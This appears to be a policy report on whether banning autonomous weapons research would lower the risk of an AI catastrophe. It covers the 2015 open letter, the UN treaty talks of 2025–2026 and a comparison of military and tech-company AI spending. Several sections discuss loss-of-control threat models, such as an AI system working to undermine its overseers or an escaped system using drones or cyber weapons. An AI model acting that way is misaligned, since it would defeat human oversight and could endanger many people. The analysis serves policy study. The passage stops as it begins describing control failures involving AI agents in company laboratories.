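# Would Banning Autonomous Weapons Research Reduce the Risk of AI Catastrophe?

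## The claim, the objection and the terms

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a human approving each attack. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Human rights groups and AI researchers have pressed for a ban, for reasons that include protecting civilians and the belief that only a person should decide to kill. Some researchers and campaigners also think that a ban on autonomous weapons, or on research into them, would make an AI catastrophe less likely. Others answer that companies and universities build most advanced AI, so a weapons ban would not reduce the main danger.

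The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which AI and robotics researchers announced on 28 July 2015 at the opening of a large AI conference. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, hosts the letter on its website and lists 34,378 signatures. The signatories thought that autonomous weapons were feasible within years, and that a global arms race would be virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need costly materials that are hard to obtain, so the signatories expected armies to mass-produce them cheaply and terrorists, dictators and warlords to get them sooner or later. The signatories wanted to prevent the race by banning "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They also worried that a public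 backlash against AI weapons could deprive society of the benefits of other AI.

VICE's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* reports that the technology journalist Evan Ackerman objected in the same week that almost nothing stops anyone who wants to build such a weapon, because the technology is cheap and plentiful. Two years later, Kyle Bogosian argued that civilian AI development was already substantial and that no military worked at its cutting edge. *Why banning autonomous killer robots wouldn't solve anything* (Burri and Robillard, 2017) added that the danger would remain even if every army obeyed a ban.

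The two sides are partly arguing about different risks. The 2015 letter contains nothing about AI systems that escape human control. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, published a week after the letter, described most critics of the weapons as people who want to preserve the human decision to kill and do not fear a robot uprising. Bogosian's point about where AI research happens therefore counts most against the claim that a ban would slow down advanced AI, which the signatories did not make. It counts much less against their worry about cheap weapons in the hands of terrorists, which Ackerman's point does address.

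The signatories also did not explicitly ask for a research ban, meaning a prohibition on studying or designing autonomous weapons rather than on making, holding or using them. Some readers still thought they were asking for one. The Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marines commando Tom Simpson, in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, treated the letter as a call to end research and development, and preferred regulation.

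### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition depends on what a weapon does. Its appearance is irrelevant, and so, perhaps surprisingly, is the presence of AI: as the Turkish news outlet Anews pointed out in November 2026, some autonomous weapons use none. (A ban on those could hardly affect the risk from AI one way or the other.)

The 2015 letter gives an example that falls well inside the definition, an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them. People write the description and launch the quadcopter, but nobody looks at the particular victim and approves the attack. A group of government experts that meets under a UN weapons convention has provisionally taken the same view. Its working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even when a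 human has set the target's parameters.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition if its crew picks the target and decides to fire, even if it has the same airframe, camera and missile as an autonomous one. So does an AI system that only advises a commander, such as one that sorts satellite images and recommends a list of targets. The Future of Life Institute drew this line in a later post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, which sets aside AI that supports human decisions, from strategy to target identification. Advisory systems can still be dangerous, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them. A general who trusts bad advice from one in a nuclear crisis could do far more damage than a quadcopter could.

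Some existing weapons complicate any definition of an autonomous weapon. Popular Science gave the example of the Phalanx, a ship's defence system that a crew can set to scan the horizon for incoming missiles and fire on them automatically. On a plain reading this is an autonomous weapon, but the institute knew of nobody who wanted to prohibit automated defences on ships, and the word "offensive" in the 2015 letter seems to allow them.

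Weapons that can switch modes are harder to classify, such as a drone that normally waits for its operator's approval but can also attack without it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the expert group's session of 4 September 2026, the chair said that the group's characterisation depends on what a system is capable of, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on the purpose of the design. This makes the characterisation broad, because a software update may be all that separates a piloted drone from an autonomous one.

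*Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that more than a dozen countries are developing highly capable autonomous weapons and that fighting forces already use autonomous weapons in some current conflicts. A research ban agreed now could stop improvements to these weapons, but it would come too late to prevent the first ones.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

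An AI catastrophe is harm on the scale of civilisation in which AI is a main cause. This definition excludes most of what people dislike about autonomous weapons. If a drone mistook a wedding party for a military convoy and killed forty guests, that would be an atrocity and a good reason for stricter rules, but it would not be an AI catastrophe. So a person can consistently support a ban on moral or legal grounds and think it wouldn't reduce catastrophic risk.

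There are four main routes to harm on that scale, and autonomous weapons have a different part in each.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Definitions vary, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares several, including one from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. The report defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This can happen actively, when a system works to undermine the people in charge of it, or passively, when people stop supervising it in any meaningful way. It can happen suddenly or over years.

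*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, people can lose some control even to ordinary software, and according to the paper, this has long been possible. This report counts a loss of control as a catastrophe only if it is both severe and lasting. Autonomous weapons could contribute to one in two ways: a system that had escaped control might use them, or the race to build them might make developers careless with AI in general. The two mechanisms need separate evidence, because a ban might affect only one of them.

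War between great powers is a second route. The 2015 signatories noted that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the owner's casualties and thereby lowers the threshold for going to battle. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) similarly argues that the casualties an aggressor suffers when it must send its own people make endless war politically unfeasible. The Future of Life Institute worries more about speed. Its post on catastrophic risk describes opposing autonomous weapons that react to each other unpredictably and too fast for people to intervene. Either way, this route ends in an AI catastrophe only if a conflict grows into a very large one, most plausibly a nuclear one, and AI is a main reason it does.

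Mass killing with cheap weapons does not require a war or a great power. With guns and tanks, the number of deaths rises roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing. The institute treats a weapon as one of mass destruction if it breaks that link by letting one person directly kill many others with very little organisation. It argues that swarms of small armed drones would qualify. A terrorist group might use them, or a warlord bent on ethnic cleansing. The size of such an attack needs examining, because even the murder of several thousand people, though appalling, falls well short of harm to civilisation.

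The last route is that a small group uses AI to seize and keep control of one or more states. Turning an army on its own population has so far required many people to obey, and some of them may refuse. A weapon that cannot disobey its user removes this obstacle. The institute makes this point about atrocities in general, and adds that autonomous weapons could make it easier for states to use violence against their own citizens, though it finds it unclear whether such states would become more or less stable. Bogosian, by contrast, expected that a machine able to reason about military rules would probably resist apparently unlawful orders, much as soldiers do. Both views are guesses about machines that did not exist at the time of writing, and this route has the least evidence either way.

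Chin and colleagues report that researchers often sort AI risks into misuse, misalignment (an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend) and structural risks. Roughly, mass killing and seizure of power are misuse, loss of control is mostly misalignment, and an accidental war is structural. One of these can lead to another. A war might give a general the chance to stage a coup, or lead a government to hand more decisions to a system that it does not understand. Anyone adding up the risks has to count such a case only once, most simply under whatever started it.

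### Frontier AI and dual use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, answer questions on medicine and plan a project, while a narrower system might only recognise faces. A frontier system one year may be unremarkable the next. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the companies that develop frontier AI, and all three have safety policies that treat the weakening of human control over AI as a risk.

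An armed quadcopter only has to fly, recognise a target and fire. The institute itself describes a small one made from a microdrone, a bullet and some smartphone components. The objection has force because the systems that people fear losing control of may have little in common with the weapons a ban would name. If so, a ban could fully achieve its aim without affecting frontier AI. That isn't certain, though, because armies also want more sophisticated weapons, and they may pay for research, hire researchers or frighten rival governments into hurrying.

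A technology is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military ends. Software that lets a camera drone follow a cyclist can also help a weapon follow a soldier, and Burri and Robillard gave the example of a self-driving car that someone could turn into a weapon. Dual use weakens a ban because lawful research keeps adding to the knowledge behind the forbidden weapon. A ban broad enough to stop that research would also forbid a lot of harmless work, which makes governments and companies less willing to accept the ban.

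### What a ban can take credit for

Counterfactual reasoning compares what happens after a decision with what would have happened without it. Suppose a school removes a vending machine that sold 100 cans of cola a day. Pupils now buy 60 cans a day from the shop across the road instead, and they would have given up another 10 anyway. The removal therefore cuts consumption by only 30 cans a day. If some pupils now run across a busy road to reach the shop, the school also has to weigh that danger against the benefit.

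Likewise, a weapons ban gets credit only for preventing harm that would otherwise have happened. It gets no credit for weapons that a state would never have built or still builds in secret, or where civilian research produces the same capabilities. Any danger the ban creates counts against it, for instance if law-abiding states give up a defence that others keep. Applying this test to the four routes means asking the same four questions about each.

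The likelihood of a route is the chance that, without a ban, events would follow it all the way to a catastrophe within a stated period. Informed people disagree widely about this chance, and for loss of control in particular, the disagreement may be larger than any effect a ban could have.

However likely a route to catastrophe is, a ban can reduce the risk from it only to the extent that it depends on autonomous weapons. If an AI system that had escaped human control could do equal harm through computer networks or by manipulating people, taking away the armed drones would barely change the outcome. A massacre carried out with cheap drones, by contrast, depends on the weapons almost entirely.

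It is unclear whether states would obey a ban, and they have no treaty on these weapons yet. Anews reported that a conference in November 2026 extended the talks for another two years without opening negotiations on binding rules. How much compliance matters also depends on the route to catastrophe. The large military powers matter most for a great-power war, and a treaty might do little to reduce that risk if they stayed out of it. Terrorists do not sign treaties, so preventing mass killing would depend partly on whether states policed their own factories and exports.

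Substitution means replacing a banned activity with a lawful or hidden one that has the same effect. A state that may not use autonomous vehicles can use remotely driven ones, which, as Bogosian noted, would also spare its soldiers and so might make war just as tempting. Engineers who leave a weapons project may take jobs at a frontier AI company. In that case a ban could lower the risk of mass killing but slightly raise the risk of losing control of AI, and we would need to add up the changes in risk across all four routes to know whether it had helped.

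## What a ban would forbid, and what states have agreed so far

A ban could mean any of several rules, which would affect these risks very differently. From narrowest to broadest, a treaty could forbid states to use autonomous weapons, produce or possess them, develop them, or research them.

A ban on use alone would let an army stockpile autonomous quadcopters, as long as it never sent them out to find and kill people. Such a rule is easy to follow in peacetime, and its value depends on whether a government still follows it when losing a war. A ban on production and possession would eliminate the stockpile, which would also leave thieves and arms dealers with fewer weapons to sell to terrorists. An army could still keep a tested design and start production within months. A ban on development would remove that option by forbidding anyone to build and test prototypes. A research ban would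 also forbid studying how such a weapon might work and designing it.

Simulating an armed swarm on a computer is research, and flying a real one over a test range is development, but a lot of work falls in between. The weaker bans may discourage research indirectly, since a defence ministry has little reason to pay for the study of weapons it can never use. Still, only a research ban would directly stop people from learning how to make autonomous weapons, so it matters for this dispute whether anybody is proposing one.

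### What the main proposals contain

The 2015 open letter did not specify which of these activities its ban should cover. A ban on use alone would hardly prevent an arms race, so the signatories presumably wanted to stop production as well.

Most proposals since then have aimed at a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. They would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Shortly before the latest negotiations, the coalition, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch made a joint appeal, published as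 Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). They complain that research, development and deployment are all expanding while diplomats talk, but they request a protocol on the weapons themselves.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has offered more exact wording. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes making it illegal "to develop and use" autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording about triggers closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines. Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. This would rule out targets such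 as a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which may be back in ordinary service by the time a weapon strikes it.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using an autonomous weapon against people would not seriously risk breaking the law, for example by killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects such weapons to reach police forces, armed groups and terrorists. Most of this argument is humanitarian and would hold even without a risk of catastrophe, but the point about terrorists overlaps with the fear of mass killing. The ICRC's clause covers development but not research. It also omits production and possession, so on a literal reading a state could buy the weapons abroad and store them.

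Governments have accepted much less than this. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the CCW's group of government experts, prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects an army cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also prohibited attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons. Much of this repeated existing law that applies to every weapon. One clause went further. Under it, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring any autonomous weapon that could not be used lawfully, though they could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures.

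The chair of the group seems to have removed that clause on 3 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He suggested that the matter might return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil both regretted the loss of the paragraph, which Austria said "contained manufacturing and other issues". The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, its last. The following week, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that the result fell well below its expectations and lacked important paragraphs, which suggests that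 the clause was not restored.

The ICRC had already objected that the July version of the text did not prohibit weapons that target people and had dropped an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted to extend the prohibitions to weapons that target people, but thought this could wait for treaty negotiations.

None of these proposals would ban research, and the leading advocates of a weapons ban have not asked for that. The December draft mentions the "study" of autonomous weapons only to say that states should check at that stage whether using them would be legal, and it asks designers to take the prohibitions into account. Some governments want research explicitly protected. On the group's last day, Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, according to the United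 Nations transcript. An earlier chair's summary, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, told states not to hamper civilian or military research and development in this area.

A few of the draft's rules for weapons that stay lawful relate to loss of control. States should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. They should also ensure that people can switch it off in time or that it can disable or destroy itself. A treaty could include such rules without banning any weapons.

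### How three earlier treaties treat research

The signatories of the 2015 letter cited the treaties on biological, chemical and blinding laser weapons as cases where scientists supported a ban on the misuse of their own field. These treaties are useful precedents partly because they also dealt with technologies that have many peaceful uses.

In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs and toxins of types and in amounts "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a government would struggle to justify growing several tonnes of them. States make the same promise about weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The convention does not list research among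 the forbidden activities, although a British draft of 1969 would have forbidden research aimed at producing the weapons. In another article, states promise the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sets out this approach in more detail. States may not "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons", transfer them or use them. The definition of a chemical weapon includes toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", such as industry, farming, medicine and research. This is a purpose-based prohibition, a rule that forbids a technology for a stated purpose and leaves its other uses lawful. A cylinder of chlorine is legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon if a soldier intends to gas a trench with it. The convention even lets a state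 hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed substances, including sarin and other nerve agents, for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes.

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is much narrower. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed "to cause permanent blindness" to the naked eye, but it does not forbid states to develop, manufacture or store them. Surgical lasers and the lasers tank crews use to measure the distance to a target remain legal. The protocol also does not cover the accidental blinding of soldiers by lawful military lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would have the same legal form, but the ICRC's clause would make it stronger because the clause covers development.

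The chemical treaty shows that a ban based on purpose can achieve a lot while civilian science continues. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, and the chemical industry was still making pesticides, plastics and medicines. Compliance has been far from perfect, since the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological treaty on a large scale and Syria used chemical weapons after joining the chemical one. Even so, a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't have to stop research on computer vision or drone navigation to be worth having.

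The drawback of a rule about purposes is that it does not prevent accidents. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox that came from a research laboratory in her building. The laboratory was not making a weapon, so the Biological Weapons Convention did not forbid its work. Laboratory safety rules, which apply whatever the purpose of the research, are meant to prevent such accidents.

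If a company built a frontier AI system to write software and then lost control of it, a weapons ban based on purpose would not have forbidden any of the company's work, because that work had a peaceful purpose throughout. Such a ban fits mass killing or a seizure of power far better, because someone intends those harms. It might still affect civilian AI indirectly, but that would need separate evidence.

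Purpose is also harder to infer for software than for chemicals. The chemical and biological weapons treaties use quantity as a clue, since a thousand tonnes of mustard gas is far more than medical research needs. Code has no obvious equivalent, since a rescue service and an army could use the same program to recognise people from the air.

### What the proposals usually leave out

Autonomous cyber weapons are the most important omission for anyone worried about advanced AI. The negotiations concern conventional weapons, and campaigners are mostly thinking of machines that apply physical force. A program that picks its own targets on the internet and shuts down power stations would probably fall outside such a treaty, although it might kill more people than a drone. An AI system that had escaped human control could also use the program more easily than a drone, because it needs no factory,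 fuel or ammunition.

A ban would not cover advisory systems because a person approves each attack, even if a tired officer approves one every few seconds. The expert group's draft asks states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, but only for autonomous weapons. An army could technically comply with a ban by keeping most of the software and adding a button for an officer to approve each attack.

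Defensive systems would usually be allowed too. Ship defences such as the Phalanx fire at missiles, which are military by nature, so even the ICRC's stricter rules would permit them. The December draft also leaves open the possibility of excluding certain types of system. Allowing these defences is sensible, because a sailor has no time to approve each shot at a supersonic missile. But some machines would still react to other machines at high speed under a ban, so some risk of an accidental war would remain.

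A less obvious gap is the use of force at home. The expert group's draft is based on the law of armed conflict, and the CCW's own rules exclude riots and other internal disturbances. A government that sent armed drones against protesters might therefore break human rights law without breaking the new protocol. People who worry about a seizure of power fear something similar. The ICRC's clause would address this use better, because a state that has never developed the weapons cannot use them on its own citizens. Human Rights Watch wants the text to refer to human rights law.

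### The negotiations of 2026

The expert group's report was meant to prepare for a decision. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirms that all 128 parties to the CCW agreed on the group's basic elements during the night of 4 September, after three years of work. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP news agency report in the Express Tribune, describes the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But the group had deliberately not settled what kind of document would contain the elements, and it left the next step to the CCW's review conference, which meets every five years. France reminded the other delegations at the time that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

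Most governments wanted to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the parties to the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC said 163 states supported the resolution, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That figure overstates support for a binding treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding.

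The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November after all-night talks. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports. Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted a one-year deadline. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

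The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, as did Israel, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). In March, a Reuters story carried by ThePrint reported that the United States and Russia considered existing law sufficient. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons had big advantages. Türkiye had also said that the expert group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. During the conference, Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings.

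The News International reports that nearly 100 states favour binding rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, gives more than 100 and includes Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine took this position even though it is at war and has strong reasons to want effective drones. The exact count did not affect the result, because the CCW decides by consensus and any one party can block an agreement.

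Some delegations refused to let the mandate include the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the conference compromised and agreed to "develop" an instrument ("elaborate" in CNA's version). The expert group has until 2028 to do this and to recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group may now draft an instrument rather than only list elements for one, but the states that prevented a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

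Supporters could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. The First Committee vote suggests that many states would join. But Russia has said that discussing these weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive, and a treaty without the largest military powers would do little to restrain a war between them.

A binding treaty on autonomous weapons before 2028 therefore looks unlikely. Treaty talks in the CCW would start from a text that mostly restricts use, and a research ban would go much further than that.

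### A narrow ban and a broad ban

The effect of a ban depends heavily on its scope, so the rest of this report distinguishes between two versions. Both are hypothetical binding treaties.

The narrow ban forbids states to develop, produce, possess, transfer or use anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those that target people. It extends the ICRC's clause to cover production, possession and transfer. Research remains lawful, and so do autonomous weapons that attack only military objects. A drone that attacks tanks would therefore be legal, even though it kills their crews.

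The broad ban covers all autonomous weapons except automatic defences against incoming missiles and similar threats. It also forbids research intended to create the banned weapons. Whether research is banned still depends on its purpose, so civilian AI research stays legal even where an army could later use the results. No government or campaign discussed above has proposed the ban in this form, but people usually imagine something like it when they ask whether banning autonomous weapons research would make AI safer.

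Either version of the ban would allow a company to write software that lets a camera drone follow a cyclist. The narrow ban would also allow a military laboratory to work out on paper how an armed drone might use that software to follow a soldier, but not to build the drone. The broad ban would forbid the work on paper as well.

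## How much of AI development would continue without military research

The case that a ban would change little rests mainly on two short pieces from 2017. In one, an essay in the magazine Aeon, Burri and Robillard argued that a self-driving car could become a weapon even if every army obeyed a ban. Somebody would only have to reprogram it to run pedestrians over instead of swerving around them. They also argued that AI is already part of so many products that it is shortsighted to expect a halt to weapons development to prevent its abuse.

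In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian responded to the fear that autonomous weapons would set off an arms race and make AI less safe. He thought general AI would have so many uses that restricting it in "one or two domains" would make little difference. Governments also compete economically and for international opinion, and AI can help with both. When a reader, Lee Sharkey, pressed him on the arms race, he replied that military use was a comparatively small part of the pressure for faster AI. Bogosian had served in an artillery unit, and he disclosed that he had just started work on a research proposal for the Army Research Office.

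Put together, the objection runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is useful in so much of civilian life that companies and universities would keep developing it even if every army stopped.
2. Armies do not lead the field. They mostly adopt techniques that other people have invented.
3. So a ban would barely slow down the most capable AI systems.
4. People can turn civilian AI into autonomous weapons fairly easily.
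5. So autonomous weapons would still appear, even if every army obeyed the ban.
6. So a ban would do little to reduce the danger from AI.

The claim that AI development would continue without military research combines two claims, that civilian work would still produce dangerous general AI and that it would still produce autonomous weapons. Either could be true without the other. Similarly, if every air force closed, airlines would still pay for better jet engines, but that work would not produce fighter jets.

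Someone could also accept most of the premises and still want a ban. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics and technology group at California Polytechnic State University, said in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* that it is "a short hop from innocent research to weaponization". He found it hard to imagine how a ban could work, but he sympathised with the idea.

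### What technology companies spend

Bogosian gave no figures for his claim about civilian AI. The figures for 2026 support him strongly.

After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to a Financial Times count in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). That was 77% more than in 2025, already a record year. The total had barely changed by the end of October, when *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put it at $720 billion to $740 billion and calculated that the four companies had already spent over $515 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) points out that the total expected for 2026 is nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

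Capital spending pays for lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, and not all of it is for AI. Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) reports that the money goes primarily on AI data centre equipment. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimates that AI accounts for roughly 75% of capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle. If that share still holds, about $540 billion of the $725 billion is for AI.

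Spending on frontier AI must be lower still, because much of this equipment runs existing models for customers. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) notes that Meta also uses AI to rank posts and choose advertisements. Some of the money buys no extra computing. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to higher memory prices.

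However, capital spending does not include researchers' salaries, and the count covers only four American companies. It omits every company in China, as well as Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI and expects to spend at least $90 billion in its 2027 fiscal year.

### What armies spend

The nearest American equivalent is the Pentagon's April 2026 request to Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and other uncrewed systems and helps the armed services adopt them. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), the group had received $225.9 million the year before. Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026) notes that the request would exceed the whole defence budget of Ukraine, South Korea or Israel.

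The apparent increase of 24,000% comes mostly from a change in what the Pentagon counts. One of its officials told Task & Purpose that the request puts all the department's uncrewed efforts under one heading for the first time, including procurement, training and maintenance. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for the previous year, so a fairer comparison gives roughly a fourfold increase. Other press reports give a total of $70 billion or more. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), for example, includes other technology for countering drones.

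Little of the $54.6 billion would pay for anything that resembles AI research. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down $53.6 billion of it. The largest items are $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion to defend against other people's drones and $13.5 billion to keep forces supplied under attack. Collaborative autonomy, which roughly means getting several machines to work together, would receive $4.5 billion. The Pentagon classified the $54.6 billion as research and development money, which Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said can also buy equipment. Jay Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the drone and counter-drone funding was "all going into existing systems and technologies".

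Congress may also approve far less. All but $1 billion of the request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. By mid-October the House had proposed $60 billion of the $350 billion the administration wanted for defence through this procedure, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that a Senate committee put $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone equipment in its regular defence bill, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group.

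Another part of the request, $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, is more relevant to general AI. Of this, $46 billion would go to what MeriTalk describes as a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal". That money would mainly fund government-owned computing infrastructure, the closest military counterpart to the companies' data centres. The $46 billion is about 6% of what four companies plan to spend in a single year. Most of this spending would remain lawful under a ban on autonomous weapons, because an army can use the same computers to plan supplies, analyse satellite images or advise commanders.

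Spending on military AI is harder to estimate for China and Europe. China publishes a total for defence but does not say how much goes to AI or autonomy. Its official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.8 trillion yuan, or roughly $250 billion, though outside estimates of its real spending are higher. If China had spent the whole official budget on AI, it would still have spent only about a third as much as the four American companies plan to. European governments keep separate accounts, and these do not provide a combined figure for military AI. According to the European Defence Agency, EU members spent about €343 billion on defence in 2024. Most of that went to people and conventional equipment. The European Defence Fund, the EU's own programme for joint military research, has only about €1 billion a year across all technologies.

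### Would a ban slow frontier AI?

These figures aren't strictly comparable. The companies' figure is for the calendar year 2026 and they have already spent most of it, while the American request is for the fiscal year that began in October and may never pass. The companies are mostly buying data centres, while the Pentagon is mostly buying drones and ways to use them or shoot them down. Totals for military autonomy also depend heavily on how each source defines it. University at Buffalo's *Researchers question if banning of ‘killer robots’ actually will stop robots* (2016) cited $18 billion in the Pentagon's budget for technologies that "could form the basis" of fully autonomous weapons. That is more than the $13.4 billion the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems for fiscal 2026, but the difference probably has more to do with the definitions than with the weapons.

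Still, the gap is large enough for a rough calculation to be useful. Suppose a ban cancelled the entire $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, and each dollar would have advanced frontier AI as much as a dollar of the companies' AI spending. Both assumptions exaggerate the ban's likely effect. The loss would then equal less than 1% of the companies' $540 billion, or less than 2% if China spent as much again on similar work and also stopped. Cancelling all $54.6 billion, including the spare parts and the anti-drone guns, would raise the American figure to about 10%, but a dollar spent on spare parts is unlikely to advance frontier AI as much as one spent on chips.

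Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. That cut was larger than the Pentagon's request for collaborative autonomy. Investors could cause a much larger one. *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (Financial Express, 2026) cites a Reuters analysis showing that the four companies and Oracle spent more on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 than their businesses generated in cash. If investors lose patience with this spending, frontier AI might slow down far more than it would under any weapons treaty.

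Budgets can understate the military's influence on AI, because small military programmes have sometimes mattered a lot. The self-driving car is an example. In 2004, 2005 and 2007 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held races for driverless vehicles with top prizes of no more than $2 million. Google later hired several people from the leading teams to start its self-driving car project.

But the DARPA vehicles were unarmed, so even the broad ban would have allowed the races. An army could still pay universities to work on navigation, computer vision or more reliable software, as long as it did not intend the results for a banned weapon. A ban is therefore least likely to stop the military research that is most likely to produce a general advance.

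Bogosian's premise that armies do not lead AI development also looks at least as sound as it did in 2017. The Pentagon's drone office works with private companies, and Hurst described its job as "finding the best technology for us and working on integration", which fits an organisation that adopts AI from elsewhere. Secret military programmes could be ahead in some narrow areas, but it would be hard to hide the chips and electricity needed to rival the leading companies in general AI.

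So the objection is right that a ban's direct effect on the pace of frontier AI would probably be too small to notice. Military competition might still speed up AI indirectly, in ways that budgets for autonomous weapons do not measure, such as by frightening governments into relaxing their rules or through defence contracts with AI companies.

### Control failures in company laboratories

Even a small military programme would matter if control failed there. In 2026, however, several serious failures occurred at companies that build AI for civilian customers. They involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

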